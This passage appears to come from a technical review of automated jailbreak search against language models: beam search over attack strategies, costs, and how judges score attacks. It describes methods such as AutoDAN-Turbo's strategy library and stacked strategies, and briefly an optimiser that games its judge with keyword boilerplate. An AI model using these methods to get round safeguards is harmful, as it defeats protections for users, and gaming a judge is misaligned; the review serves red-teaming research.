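- In *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* (2026), a planner chose combinations of text and image strategies to use against GPT-5. It picked a few strategies very often and never used some others. The strategies it picked more often also succeeded more often in combination.

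In the second study, however, the attack still succeeded 94% of the time when researchers replaced the planner with random selection, although it needed more queries. Good combinations can't have been very rare in that setting, since a few random attempts reliably found them.

Yang and colleagues offer a different kind of check. They first trained an attacker model on examples that included both single biases and combinations, and then improved it with reinforcement learning, which rewarded successful attacks. On requests from AdvBench, its success rate against Llama 2 rose from 36.5% to 94.3%. The model could already combine biases before the second stage, so the gain must have come from choosing and wording them better. (Llama 2 was one of the models it practised on, which probably made the gain larger.)

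Selection may not be the only reason attacks grow longer. Later rounds of a search build on earlier ones, so length could partly reflect how long the search had been running. One way to test whether the added parts matter is to remove them from successful attacks. When Chowdhury and colleagues removed any one component from the full version of their role-play wrappers, average compliance fell by between 14 and 30 points, which suggests that the extra parts contributed, at least in those attacks.

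### What early scores can miss

A search that builds combinations one strategy at a time can miss strong pairs made of weak parts. Such a search usually scores the single strategies first, keeps the best few and drops the rest. With twelve strategies, a search that keeps the best three and follows each with every other strategy tests 3 × 11 = 33 of the 132 ordered pairs and skips the other 99. If synergy is unrelated to how well a strategy does alone, about three quarters of the synergistic pairs will be among those 99.

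The harm from pruning depends on how strong the missed pairs are. A pair whose parts succeed 1% and 2% of the time can reach 5% and count as synergistic, but it is useless to an attacker who can use fictional framing and succeed 63% of the time. Pruning would have done no harm on the role-play averages. A search that kept only the best option at each step would start with the instructions, add the scenario and then the persona, and reach the strongest attack. It would skip the pair of persona and scenario, the two weakest components, but that pair was not the best one. The same search would have missed that pair even if it had been the only strong one.

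A single strong strategy can also cause a search to miss good combinations. In the twelve-strategy study, a search that kept only fictional framing would next have tested mostly pairs that did worse than fictional framing alone. A researcher might then have concluded that combining strategies doesn't help, even though the synergistic pairs were among the strategies the search had dropped.

Some strategies, such as the augmentations that Timm and colleagues describe, have no meaningful score of their own because they don't carry a request. A red-teamer can attach a persona to a plain request and measure the result, but that score may be a poor guide to how useful the persona would be with a good core strategy. Trying an augmentation with several core strategies would give it a fairer first score, but would take more queries before the search begins.

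## How beam search looks for strong combinations

Beam search builds combinations one strategy at a time. At each step, it extends every partial combination it has kept in every allowed way, scores the results and keeps the best $W$, where $W$ is the beam width. A width of 1 makes it the same as greedy search, which keeps only the best partial combination, and a very large width makes it an exhaustive search.

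Speech recognition systems used beam search in the 1970s, long before there were attacks on AI models. Early attacks that used it targeted text classifiers, and each step changed a letter or a word instead of adding a strategy.

### Beam search over letters and words

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a classifier that read news stories letter by letter and sorted them into four categories. Their search changed one character at a time to raise the classifier's loss. Trying every change would be expensive, since a text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols allows about 14,000 substitutions. But the researchers had the model's weights, so they could compute one gradient and use it to estimate the effect of every substitution at once. They scored a sequence of $r$ changes by adding up the estimated effect of each one:

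$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \frac{\partial J(x_{i-1})}{\partial c_i}.$$

$J$ is the loss, $c_i$ is the $i$-th change, and $x_{i-1}$ is the text just before that change, so $x_0$ is the original text. The program recomputes the gradient after each change, so the later terms reflect the earlier changes. Finding $r$ changes with beam width $W$ takes about $W \times r$ gradient computations.

Using a beam width of 10 and changing at most 10% of the characters, the search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories, even when an attack counted only if the classifier was at least 90% confident in the wrong category. Greedy search did worse, especially when high confidence was required. Swapping whole words was much harder. Under rules meant to preserve the meaning, the researchers found successful swaps of one or two words for only 41 film reviews, about 2% of those a sentiment classifier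 had labelled correctly.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained the news classifier on attacks. To save time, they generated these attacks by using a single gradient to pick the most promising substitutions and making them all at once. The training lowered the success rate of the full beam search from 98.2% to 69.3%. They attributed the classifier's remaining failures mainly to training against a weaker attacker than the one used in testing. Mądry and colleagues found the same problem with one-step attacks on images.

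The gradient shortcut doesn't work for strategies, so a search over them has to try each extension on the target. Translating a request or putting it inside a story changes the text too much for a gradient to predict the effect well.

Black-box attacks that swap words are closer to this situation, because they also have to try each candidate. If a text has $n$ words and each has $T$ possible replacements, there are $(T+1)^n - 1$ altered texts, or about 60 million for ten words with five replacements each. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of searching such a space, with the same allowed swaps for every method. Earlier researchers had often not kept the swaps the same, and without that control a new search method can look better just because it comes with a longer list of synonyms.

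The table shows their results for one set of synonyms, with BERT, a widely used language model, as the classifier.

| | Width 1 | Width 4 | Width 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, success rate | 63.2% | 65.9% | 67.3% |
| Yelp reviews, average queries | 1,480 | 5,033 | 9,674 |
| Film reviews, success rate | 59.4% | 64.6% | 65.8% |
| Film reviews, average queries | 69 | 170 | 303 |

Across these two datasets and three sets of synonyms, widening the beam from 1 to 8 raised the success rate by between 1.2 and 6.4 percentage points and took roughly three to seven times as many queries. So greedy search (width 1) was nearly as good. This is probably because most synonym swaps push the classifier in the same direction whatever the other words are, so starting with the best single swap rarely leads to a weak combination. The role-play experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues showed that strategies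 interact much more strongly, so a wider beam could matter more for them.

### When early choices are bad

Zhao, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through An Improved Beam Search Algorithm*, pointed out that if the first $W$ candidates plain beam search keeps are all bad, everything it tries afterwards builds on them. Their version of the plain search also had to replace one more word at every step, even when no replacement helped.

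They fixed this by keeping the old candidates, so each step adds the best $W$ new texts to everything the search has kept so far. On two sets of reviews, the fixed search with a width of 1 succeeded more often than the plain search with a width of 6.

The repaired beam's advantage is smaller than that comparison suggests, because the beam grows at each step. At a nominal width of 1, it extends one text in the first step, two in the second and three in the third, for a total of 55 extensions over ten words. A plain beam of width 6 extends one text in the first step and six in each of the other nine, which is also 55. The repaired beam therefore did better with a similar amount of work on short texts, but it would take much more work on texts with many more words.

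A cheaper repair keeps the width fixed and makes the previous beam compete with the new candidates. If $B_i$ is the beam after step $i$, the next one is

$$B_{i+1} = \text{the best } W \text{ of } \big(B_i \cup \text{extensions of } B_i\big).$$

*AdvExpander* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used this rule in an attack that inserts extra phrases into a sentence. If no insertion at a given point helps, the unchanged version stays in the beam and the search moves on to the next point. *BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023) applied the same rule to word swaps. Against BERT on film reviews, its success rate rose from 89.0% at beam width 1 to 91.6% at width 5 and 92.6% at width 10, while the average number of queries rose from 101 to 313 and 516.

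Both repairs protect the search against a bad extension, but neither can bring back a candidate that the first cut wrongly kept out of the beam.

### The library behind AutoDAN-Turbo

The clearest example of a beam search over attack strategies builds on *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024). That system makes its own list of strategies from a record of its attacks, so it doesn't have to rely on one written by people.

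The system starts with 50 harmful requests and no strategies. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target responds, and a scorer rates the response numerically. The system repeats this many times, logging each prompt, response and score, and then compares pairs of log entries. If the second prompt scored higher than the first, another language model describes what changed, and the system adds the description to the strategy library with a name, a definition and an example.

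A strategy in this library is therefore anything that seems to have raised the score, and it may itself combine simpler techniques. For example, Liu and colleagues show one that combines an expert's endorsement with testimonials from ordinary users. Their libraries contained between 21 and 73 strategies, depending on which models they used to build them.

The system stores each strategy with an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning) of the response it improved on. When the target gives a new response, the system looks for the most similar stored responses, on the theory that a strategy that worked after a similar refusal may work again. It picks twice as many strategies as it needs by similarity, then keeps the half with the largest past gains in score.

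If the best strategy previously raised the score by more than 5 points, the attacker model uses that strategy alone. If the best gain was between 2 and 5 points, the attacker model receives all the strategies in that range and may combine them. If the best gain was less than 2, the system tells the attacker model to avoid these strategies and think of something else. So AutoDAN-Turbo can already combine strategies, but it leaves the choice to the attacker model and tries only one prompt per turn. For each request, it stops when the score passes 8.5 or after 150 turns.

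On the 400 requests of HarmBench, the better version of the system averaged a 57.7% success rate across eight target models, compared with 33.1% for the next-best method. It had already gone through the same requests five times to extend its library, which probably helped. However, the researchers gave the other methods the same total number of attempts, and the system's success rate fell by less than 4% on requests from other datasets.

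### One turn of the beam search

Liu and Xiao (2025), in *AutoDAN-Reasoning*, kept the library and changed how the system uses it. In place of a single prompt, each turn now runs a search over sets of strategies. If $K$ is the number of strategies in the pool and $C$ is the largest number allowed in a combination, a turn works like this:

1. Look up the $K$ strategies in the library that best fit the target's last response. $K$ is larger than $W$, and larger than the number that AutoDAN-Turbo would normally retrieve.
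2. Take the first $W$ of them. For each one, the attacker model writes a prompt that uses the strategy, the target responds, and the scorer rates the response. These $W$ single strategies are the first beam.
3. Extend every combination in the beam by one strategy from the pool that it doesn't contain yet, in every possible way.
4. Have the attacker model write a prompt for each new combination, send it to the target, score the response, and keep the $W$ combinations with the highest scores.
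5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the combinations contain $C$ strategies.
6. Pass on the best prompt. The target's response to it decides which strategies the next turn retrieves, and the attacker model also sees the prompt and its result.

The attacker model blends the strategies into a single prompt, and it writes that prompt from scratch each time the search adds a strategy to the list. A prompt written for strategies a and b may therefore lack whatever made the prompt for a alone effective. In word-swap attacks on classifiers, by contrast, the first swap is still in the text when the search makes a second.

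Step 2 fills the first beam with the first $W$ strategies the library returns, and it saves $K - W$ attempts by not trying the rest. Those remaining strategies can join a combination later, but they can't start one. The first cut therefore depends on how well the strategies did in the past, after similar responses, and not on how well they do now. This may help strategies that are useless alone, since a low score can't remove them at this stage.

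The search can also produce the same set twice. If a and b are both in the beam, extending a by b gives the same set as extending b by a. The pseudocode doesn't check for this, so it makes both attempts and can keep both copies in the next beam. A beam of width 8 might then hold only five or six different combinations. Removing the copies is easy, although a second attempt can still be useful if the attacker model writes a different prompt for it.

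Finally, Liu and Xiao describe the output in two ways. In their text, a turn returns the best combination found anywhere in the search. In their pseudocode, it returns the best from the last beam, which contains only combinations of exactly $C$ strategies. The difference matters because adding a strategy often hurts. Suppose that the best single strategy scores 7, the best pair 8 and the best triple 4. With $C = 3$, the text's version returns the pair, while the pseudocode returns the triple, which scores lower than the best single strategy. A program can fix this simply by storing the best prompt found so far, or by letting the previous beam compete with the new candidates, as Shao and colleagues did.

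### The number of attempts

The cost of a turn follows from the steps. The first beam takes $W$ attempts. When the search is building combinations of size $c$, each of the $W$ combinations in the beam already contains $c - 1$ strategies, so there are $K - (c - 1) = K - c + 1$ strategies left to add. The total is

$$W + \sum_{c=2}^{C} W(K - c + 1) = W\left[1 + (C-1)\left(K - \tfrac{C}{2}\right)\right].$$

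For a pool of 50 strategies, combinations of up to four and a width of 8, this is

$$8 + 8 \times (49 + 48 + 47) = 1{,}160 \text{ attempts}.$$

The number of different sets is

$$\binom{50}{1} + \binom{50}{2} + \binom{50}{3} + \binom{50}{4} = 251{,}175,$$

so the search tries less than half a percent of them. If the pool doubles to 100 strategies, the cost roughly doubles to 2,360 attempts, while the number of sets grows about sixteenfold to 4.1 million. Allowing a fifth strategy with the original pool adds only 368 attempts, but it raises the number of sets to almost 2.4 million. This is why beam search is attractive, and also why it can miss so much: its cost grows slowly because it ignores a larger and larger share of the possibilities.

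Each attempt takes three model calls, one each to the attacker model, the target and the scorer, so the 1,160 attempts in one turn on one request take 3,480 calls. The pseudocode has no early exit within a turn, so it makes all of these calls even if the first prompt succeeds. If no prompt succeeds earlier, a single request could take 174,000 attempts by AutoDAN-Turbo's limit of 150 turns.

Liu and Xiao run a separate search for each request to find a combination that works on it. To find one that works in general, a red-teamer would instead run a single search and score each candidate on a batch of requests. With 50 requests per candidate, the search above needs 58,000 responses from the target, while testing every set needs 12.6 million. At one response per second, that is 16 hours instead of 145 days.

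### A worked example

An invented example with four strategies and $C = 2$ shows how the beam width determines what the search finds. The numbers on the diagonal are the success rates of single strategies, and the other numbers are the success rates of pairs.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 30% | 28% | 35% | 20% |
| **b** | | 25% | 30% | 60% |
| **c** | | | 10% | 80% |
| **d** | | | | 5% |

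The best pair is c with d, although these are the two weakest strategies. Suppose that the red-teamer first tests all four strategies alone and fills the first beam with the best of them. (For simplicity, the scores are exact. In practice they are noisy, which causes further mistakes.)

| Width | First beam | New pairs that it tests | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | ab, ac, ad | ac, 35% |
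| 2 | a, b | the same, plus bc and bd | bd, 60% |
| 3 | a, b, c | the same, plus cd | cd, 80% |

At width 1 the search keeps only a, the best single strategy, and ends with a pair that is only slightly better than a alone. At width 2 it also keeps b and finds bd. It needs width 3 to keep c after the first round and try it with d.

Width 3 succeeds here because there are only six pairs and it tests them all. Including the four tests of single strategies, it makes 4 + 3 × 3 = 13 attempts to cover ten different sets, because it tests ab, ac and bc twice. A large pool has too many pairs to test them all, so the search can't find a pair like cd unless c or d enters the first beam for some reason other than their strength as a pair.

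Retrieval order could be such a reason. If the library returned d first, even a search with a width of 1 would test ad, bd and cd and find the best pair after four attempts. If it returned a first, the search would end at ac as before. So starting from retrieval rank can be better or worse than starting from scores, depending on whether past gains help predict which strategies combine well. Liu and Xiao did not compare the two.

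The fixes from the word-swap attacks make no difference in this example. At width 2, ranking the single strategies together with the pairs still leaves bd and ac as the best two, and c is never extended.

A wider beam isn't always better, either. Suppose that bc succeeded 40% of the time and that the search went on to triples. At width 2, bd and bc would push ac out of the beam, so the search could not reach the triple acd. At width 1, it would keep ac and test acd in the next step. If acd were the best triple, only the narrower search would find it.

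### Results on three models

Liu and Xiao tested their method on the 400 HarmBench requests, with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as both attacker and scorer. They used a separate model, the HarmBench classifier, to determine which attacks succeeded. This is a sensible precaution because a search that picks the highest of many scores will also pick attacks that the scorer rated too highly.

They compared beam search with AutoDAN-Turbo and with best-of-$N$. In each turn of best-of-$N$, the attacker model writes $N$ prompts from the same retrieved strategies, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The targets were two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models and OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from April 2025.

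| Success rate | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67.8% | 68.9% | 21.2% |
| Best-of-2 | 71.0% | 72.4% | 22.4% |
| Best-of-4 | 78.6% | 81.2% | 24.9% |
| Best-of-8 | 79.4% | 82.0% | 26.1% |
| Beam search, width 2 | 68.1% | 70.3% | 26.8% |
| Beam search, width 4 | 76.4% | 83.6% | 28.0% |
| Beam search, width 8 | 81.3% | 84.5% | 33.7% |

Beam search with a width of 8 had the highest success rate on every model. On the two Llama models, its lead over best-of-8 was only 1.9 and 2.5 percentage points. With 400 requests, a success rate near 80% has a standard error of about 2 points, so these leads could be due to chance. Some of the rates, such as 78.6%, can't come from a single pass over 400 requests, because each request counts for 0.25 points. They may be averages over several runs, in which case the noise is smaller. The 7.6-point lead on o4-mini is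 more convincing because it is more than twice its standard error.

Narrow beams did much worse. With a width of 2, beam search did worse than best-of-2 on both Llama models and barely improved on AutoDAN-Turbo for the smaller one. With a width of 4, it did worse than best-of-4 on the smaller Llama. One possible cause is that a beam of width 2 starts from just two strategies after the first cut. If the program follows the pseudocode, another possible cause is that it returns only combinations of size $C$, so it would sometimes discard a good single strategy in favour of a worse combination.

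Liu and Xiao conclude that best-of-$N$ explores different prompts for a single strategy, while beam search finds strategies that work well together, and that this is especially useful against well-defended models. The results on o4-mini are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it, because searching over combinations isn't the only difference between the two methods.

### Unequal budgets

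The largest difference is the number of attempts. Best-of-8 makes eight attempts per turn. A beam of width 8 makes many more, but the exact number is unknown because Liu and Xiao give neither $K$ nor $C$. The algorithm requires $K$ to be larger than $W$, so $K$ is at least 9, and a search over combinations needs $C$ to be at least 2. The beam therefore makes at least 8 + 8 × 8 = 72 attempts, nine times as many as best-of-8.

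| Width or $N$ | Best-of-$N$, attempts per turn | Beam search, minimum | Beam search with $K = 50$, $C = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 290 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 580 |
| 8 | 8 | 72 | 1,160 |

This makes the losses of the narrow beams look worse. On the Llama models, a beam that made at least six attempts per turn did worse than two independent prompts. (These are attempts per turn and not totals. A method that succeeds early needs fewer turns, which reduces the gap somewhat for the better method.)

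With the same budget, best-of-$N$ might have matched beam search's 33.7% on o4-mini, depending on how many prompts that budget allowed. Going from two prompts to four added 2.5 points to best-of-$N$, and going from four to eight added 1.2. If every further doubling added another 1.2 points, which is optimistic, best-of-$N$ would reach about 30% with 72 prompts and almost 35% with 1,160. So if Liu and Xiao used a small pool and short combinations, searching over combinations probably did help on o4-mini. If they used something like 50 strategies and combinations of four, the number of attempts alone might explain the result.

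Beam search also had a larger pool of strategies to draw on, so its gain may come partly from strategies that were not available to best-of-$N$. Best-of-$N$ was not always limited to one strategy, since AutoDAN-Turbo's rules sometimes give the attacker model several to combine. It may also have been weaker than necessary, because extra attempts help less if the prompts vary little. Liu and Xiao set the temperature to zero in all experiments, which normally makes a model give the same output for the same input. They asked for $N$ distinct prompts, but the pseudocode calls the attacker model $N$ times with the same strategies.

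A fairer test would compare single strategies, random combinations, and the combinations that beam search picks, all drawn from the same pool and given the same number of attempts. If beam search's combinations did best, the advantage would come from the search itself. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a test or a replication of the original results.

A more elaborate search can do worse than independent sampling with the same number of attempts. In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each method 120 attempts per request against four models. Independent sampling succeeded on 55.9% of requests on average, while TAP, which refines prompts in a branching tree, averaged about 15%. The study did not include a beam search over strategies, but the result gives some reason for caution about it.

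The ranking isn't stable, though. Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, measured a 67% success rate for TAP on GPT-4.1 mini with ten queries, whereas Hu and colleagues measured between 14.5% and 39% on the same model with 120 attempts. The two groups used different requests and attacker models, and these differences evidently mattered more than the twelvefold difference in budget.

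*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) instead runs beam search over the target's own output, keeping the most likely partial responses to a fixed prompt and extending them token by token. With the same token budget, beam search found jailbreaks for 84.4% of prompts on the open model Vicuna, compared with 91.4% for random sampling. On Llama 2, the figures were 3.1% and 3.9%. The most likely response of a model trained to refuse is often a refusal, so keeping the most likely beginnings steers the search away from jailbreaks. Beam search over attack strategies has a better guide because it ranks candidates by how badly the target failed, but it also depends on how well a partial combination's score predicts the finished combination's performance.

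A small query budget can also make beam search impractical. Tan and colleagues ran AutoDAN-Turbo, without the beam, on newer models with ten queries per request. It succeeded on 44% of requests against GPT-4.1 mini, 22% against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 4% against Claude Haiku 5.5. The first of the ten queries uses no strategy, because there is no response yet to search the library with. A beam of width 8 would use the next eight to test single strategies, leaving one query to test a combination.

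## How candidate attacks are scored

At each step, beam search ranks its candidates by score and discards most of them. The score can come from the probabilities that the target assigns to its own words, a judge's yes-or-no verdicts, or a judge's grades.

### Losses, verdicts and grades

GCG and similar attacks use probabilities. The attacker chooses how a compliant answer would begin, for instance "Here is the recipe", and looks for a prompt that makes this opening likely. If the opening consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the loss of a prompt $p'$ is

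$$\ell(p') = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log \Pr(y_t \mid p', y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The loss can fall while the target is still refusing every time. If a new strategy raises the probability of the opening from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the loss drops from 13.8 to 9.2. Computing the loss also doesn't require a judge. But the attacker needs the target's probabilities for words the attacker chooses, which a black-box attacker often can't get. A likely opening also doesn't guarantee an answer, and a combination that asks for the reply in cipher would score badly even if it worked.

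A yes-or-no verdict requires only the target's response and a judge. The average verdict over many requests is the attack success rate, which is what the red-teamer ultimately wants to know. But this rate is a poor guide early in a search, because most weak strategies get the same score. If each strategy is tested on five requests, one that works 2% of the time has a 90% chance of failing on all of them. In a pool of 50 such strategies, about 45 would score zero, and the search would have to choose among them arbitrarily.

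A graded score can distinguish between some failed attacks. Suppose a target has been trained not to give out bread recipes. On a scale from 1 to 10, a judge might give 1 to a flat refusal, 3 to a refusal that explains what yeast does, and 6 to a recipe without quantities. A strategy that raises the average score from 1 to 3 has produced no successes, but combining it with just one more strategy may produce some.

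Average grades can also mislead. A combination that scores 10 on two requests and 1 on the other eight averages 2.8, which is lower than the 3.0 average of a combination that scores 3 on all ten and never succeeds. A sensible compromise is to use grades to choose which partial combinations to extend and success rates to choose the final attack.

The best-known graded score is StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced because many researchers were counting any response without an explicit refusal as a success. A judge model decides whether the target refused and rates the response from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1,

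$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A response rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5)/2 = 0.625. Every refusal scores 0, however close the target came to answering. That is right for a final measurement, but a search can't use these scores to compare strategies that still result in refusals.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used pairwise comparisons instead of numerical scores to choose which prompts to keep. A judge compared the responses to two prompts and picked the more unsafe one, voting several times with the order swapped. No later prompt can outscore one that has reached the top of a fixed scale, but a comparison can still find a better one. The system only had to compare each new prompt with the one it might replace, while a beam search would need many more comparisons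 to find the best $W$ of several hundred candidates.

### Picking a winner from five requests

Suppose that 20 candidates each have a true success rate of 40%, and that a red-teamer tests each on five requests. If $X$ is the number of successes for one candidate, the chance of four or five is

$$\Pr(X \ge 4) = 5(0.4)^4(0.6) + (0.4)^5 \approx 0.087.$$

The chance that at least one of the 20 does this well is

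$$1 - (1 - 0.087)^{20} \approx 0.84.$$

Suppose 20 candidate attacks each have a true success rate of 40%, and each is scored on five requests. On average, the highest score will be about 80%, twice the true rate. Doumbouya and colleagues' h4rm3l search also used five-request estimates.

The red-teamer therefore has to test the winner again on new requests and discard the original score. The first five requests may happen to suit that combination, and rerunning them would repeat the advantage. On 50 new requests, a candidate with a true rate of 40% will usually score between about 33% and 47%. Picking the best of several retested finalists introduces a smaller version of the same bias, so the final figure then needs another set of new requests.

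Souly and colleagues calculated that their 313 test requests are enough to estimate an average score to within 0.046 with 90% confidence, in the worst case. With five requests, the same formula gives a margin of 0.37.

Judges can be overfitted in the same way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents rather than jailbreaks, describes a judge prompt that its developers tuned on 15 cases. The judge matched human labels on 80% of those cases but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If its verdicts on the original 15 stayed the same, it matched the labels on 16 of the other 39.

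When a search targets a single request, retesting means sending the winning prompt again several times. As with Huang's random chains, many weak attempts can add up to a high success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sent 160 requests, unmodified by any attack, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature. The judge counted at least one success for 83% of the requests, though this figure is higher because some of them were not really harmful. So a success rate that allows many tries is not comparable with one that allows a single try.

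### More requests or a wider beam

With a fixed number of responses, testing each candidate on more requests means testing fewer candidates. Suppose a pool has 20 strategies, and the red-teamer can collect 1,900 responses for the step from single strategies to ordered pairs. One of the 380 pairs succeeds 70% of the time, and the others succeed 40% of the time. The scores of the single strategies don't help identify the better pair.

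| Beam width | Pairs tested | Requests per pair | Chance of testing the good pair | Chance of then keeping it | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190 | 10 | 50% | about 60% | 30% |
| 5 | 95 | 20 | 25% | about 85% | 21% |
| 2 | 38 | 50 | 10% | about 99% | 10% |
| 1 | 19 | 100 | 5% | nearly 100% | 5% |

The widest beam does best here, even though it drops the good pair four times in ten after testing it. Its scores are unreliable, since there is a 90% chance that at least one ordinary pair will score 8 out of 10 or better.

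The result reverses if the good pair always starts with the best single strategy and the first tests identify that strategy correctly. Beams of every width then test the good pair, and the narrowest is the least likely to discard it. The right balance depends on how well single-strategy scores predict the scores of combinations. The study of 132 pairs by Bugnot and colleagues suggests that they often predict them poorly.

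The red-teamer can also split the budget, testing all 190 pairs on five requests each and then the best 38 on 25 more each. This also takes 1,900 responses, and most of the second 950 go to pairs with a realistic chance of making the next beam.

### When the search finds the judge's mistakes

More requests reduce random error, but they don't help if the judge consistently mistakes a certain kind of response for a success. The search selects prompts only by score, so it will favour those that produce such responses. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an optimiser that learned which keywords its judge rewarded and raised its scores by wrapping every answer in meaningless boilerplate full of them.

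Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of judge errors on a measured success rate. Let $\alpha$ be the true rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of other responses that it wrongly counts as successes. On average,

$$\text{measured ASR} = t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

In one example, two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of the responses from each correctly. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Judge errors can also differ between two combinations of strategies used on the same model, so the search may keep the less effective one.

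False positives matter more when the search needs only one successful response. A width-8 beam search makes 72 attempts per turn under the smaller settings considered earlier and 1,160 under the larger ones. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 52% after 72 attempts and almost 100% after 1,160.

### Testing the judges

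*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four judges on 596 responses, each labelled by three people. Precision is the share of attacks marked successful by the judge that actually succeeded, and recall is the share of successful attacks that the judge marked as successful.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% |
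| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% |

The three chat models missed many real successes. They are small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so a leading model would probably do better. Adding a refusal sentence before a harmful answer changed 39% to 88% of their correct verdicts, compared with 0.4% for the classifier. A search that used one of these chat models as its judge could therefore discard a working combination just because the target's answers begin with an apology.

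Gao suggests correcting for false positives by multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision, but this can leave most of the error in place when an attack rarely works. Gao's figures imply that the judge wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless responses. If an attack really succeeds 5% of the time, the measured rate would then be about 20%. Multiplying by the precision of 0.835 gives 17%, still more than three times the true rate, because only a quarter of the flagged responses are real successes. To correct the score properly, researchers need human labels for responses to the attack they are measuring.

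*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four open models under five attacks, including plain requests sent repeatedly. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four widely used judges were on average only slightly more accurate than chance. One of them, the HarmBench classifier, was right 90% of the time in Gao's test.

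The difference probably comes largely from the choice of responses. Schwinn and colleagues labelled only responses that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals. Their result doesn't show how accurate judges are on everything a target writes, but it is relevant to a search because a search also ends up with responses that a judge has flagged. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 of the flagged responses were harmful and 5,205 were harmless, although the percentages are swapped in the paper.

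These errors can change which attack looks best. In one comparison, the attack with the highest measured success rate made random changes to a prompt's characters, with up to 10,000 tries per request. After Schwinn and colleagues corrected for each attack's precision, its success rate was the lowest. They also found that people did not consistently judge responses to be more harmful as the attacks were optimised. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

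In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) gave three small judge models the same instructions. The measured success rate of one gradient-based attack was 6% with Qwen 3.5 9B, 10% with Ministral 3 8B and 88% with Gemma 4 12B. Because the judge also took part in the attack, each rate came from a separate run, and some of the difference may come from the attacks themselves.

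The StrongREJECT rubric did not solve the problem. With these judges, its scores for refusals were off by an average of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Souly and colleagues had measured an average error of 0.077 across 1,361 responses of all kinds, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The two sets of responses differ, but a rubric evidently can't make up for a judge that applies it poorly.

Davis and colleagues propose a different test. A model reads only the response and infers what request it would answer. A second model call then checks whether this reconstruction matches the original request better than several similar decoys do. For the same attack, this test reduced the range of measured success rates from 82 percentage points to 12. It rarely counted refusals as successes but missed many real successes, so it is safer for reporting results than for guiding an early search.

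A common precaution is to use one judge during the search and another for the final result, as Liu and Xiao did. Samvelyan and colleagues also reported results from two judges that did not pick the winners. Those judges agreed with people on 81% and 78% of a sample of 100, about as often as two people agreed with each other (83%). The judge in the h4rm3l study was 78% accurate.

A second judge helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Schwinn and colleagues found that one judge was right on only 17% of the responses that three other judges had all misjudged, compared with 54% overall. Having people read a sample of the winning responses is slower, but it can catch errors that the judges share.

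### Useful answers and garbled ones

A target may also stop refusing but give a useless answer. Researchers had reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4 for an attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues later reran it, the full responses were mostly vague or incoherent.

Researchers applied 37 attacks to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, to separate the attacks' effects on a model's willingness to answer from their effects on its ability. The attacks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's scores on 171 harmless exam questions. A search that rewards any response other than a refusal may therefore select combinations of attacks that make the answers worse.

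The loss is much smaller on stronger models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Anthropic researchers applied their 28 attacks, some of which stack several strategies, to harmless multiple-choice questions from five biology and science benchmarks. For each attack, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer, such as telling the model to decode the text first, and kept the best score. They chose the score without an attack the same way.

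The table shows the share of normal accuracy that each model lost, averaged over the attacks. GPQA Diamond requires the most reasoning of the five benchmarks, and WMDP Bio mainly tests recall.

| Model | All five benchmarks | GPQA Diamond | WMDP Bio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 39% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24% | 27% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 24% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12% | 18% | 7% |
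| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11% | 17% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 8% | 6% | 2% |

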